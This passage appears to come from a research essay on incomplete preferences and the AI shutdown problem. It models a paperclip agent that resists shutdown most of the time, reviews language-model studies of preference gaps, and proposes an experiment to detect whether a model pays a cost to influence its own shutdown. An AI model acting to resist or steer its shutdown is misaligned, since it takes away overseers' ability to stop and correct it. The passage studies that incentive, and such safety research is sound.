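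A mixture of this kind would give a model real gaps in its behavior. Suppose the model draws one of its rankings at random for each choice and acts on it. It will choose X over Y every time only if every ranking places X above Y, so on the behavioral definition its preferences follow the unanimity rule. But these gaps wouldn't protect the shutdown button. In the earlier model of the paperclip agent, each utility function adds a bonus k, between −5 and 5, to long lives, and those with k above −0.75 favor Resist. If the agent drew k uniformly from that range for each choice, it would resist 57.5 percent of the time.

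*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that it would be difficult to make a language model respect the gaps in an incomplete preference just by describing the preference to it. Two models were given someone's ranking of single items and asked to compare bundles of them. They answered correctly whenever the ranking settled the comparison, so they could apply the ranking to bundles. But when the ranking left the bundles incomparable, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide," and instead chose using a rule that nobody had given them.

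None of these studies tests an agent that acts on the maxmin rule where its justified preference has gaps. The experiments with DReST train gaps into behavior without a separate justified preference, and the studies of stated preferences don't identify the rule that turns an undecided comparison into a choice. Most of those studies ask models to say what they would choose, but the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had to carry out the tasks they picked.

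An experimenter could combine these methods by first asking the model which of two options it could defend, allowing "neither" as an answer. The model would then face the same choice with real consequences, in a case like the mayor's speech, where it loses a point at either length if it influences shutdown. If it answered "neither" but reliably gave up the point to make one length more likely, its behavioral preference would have filled the gap and restored the incentive to interfere. The experimenter would have to offer chances to make the shorter length more likely as well as the longer one, since a maxmin agent may give up a point for either.
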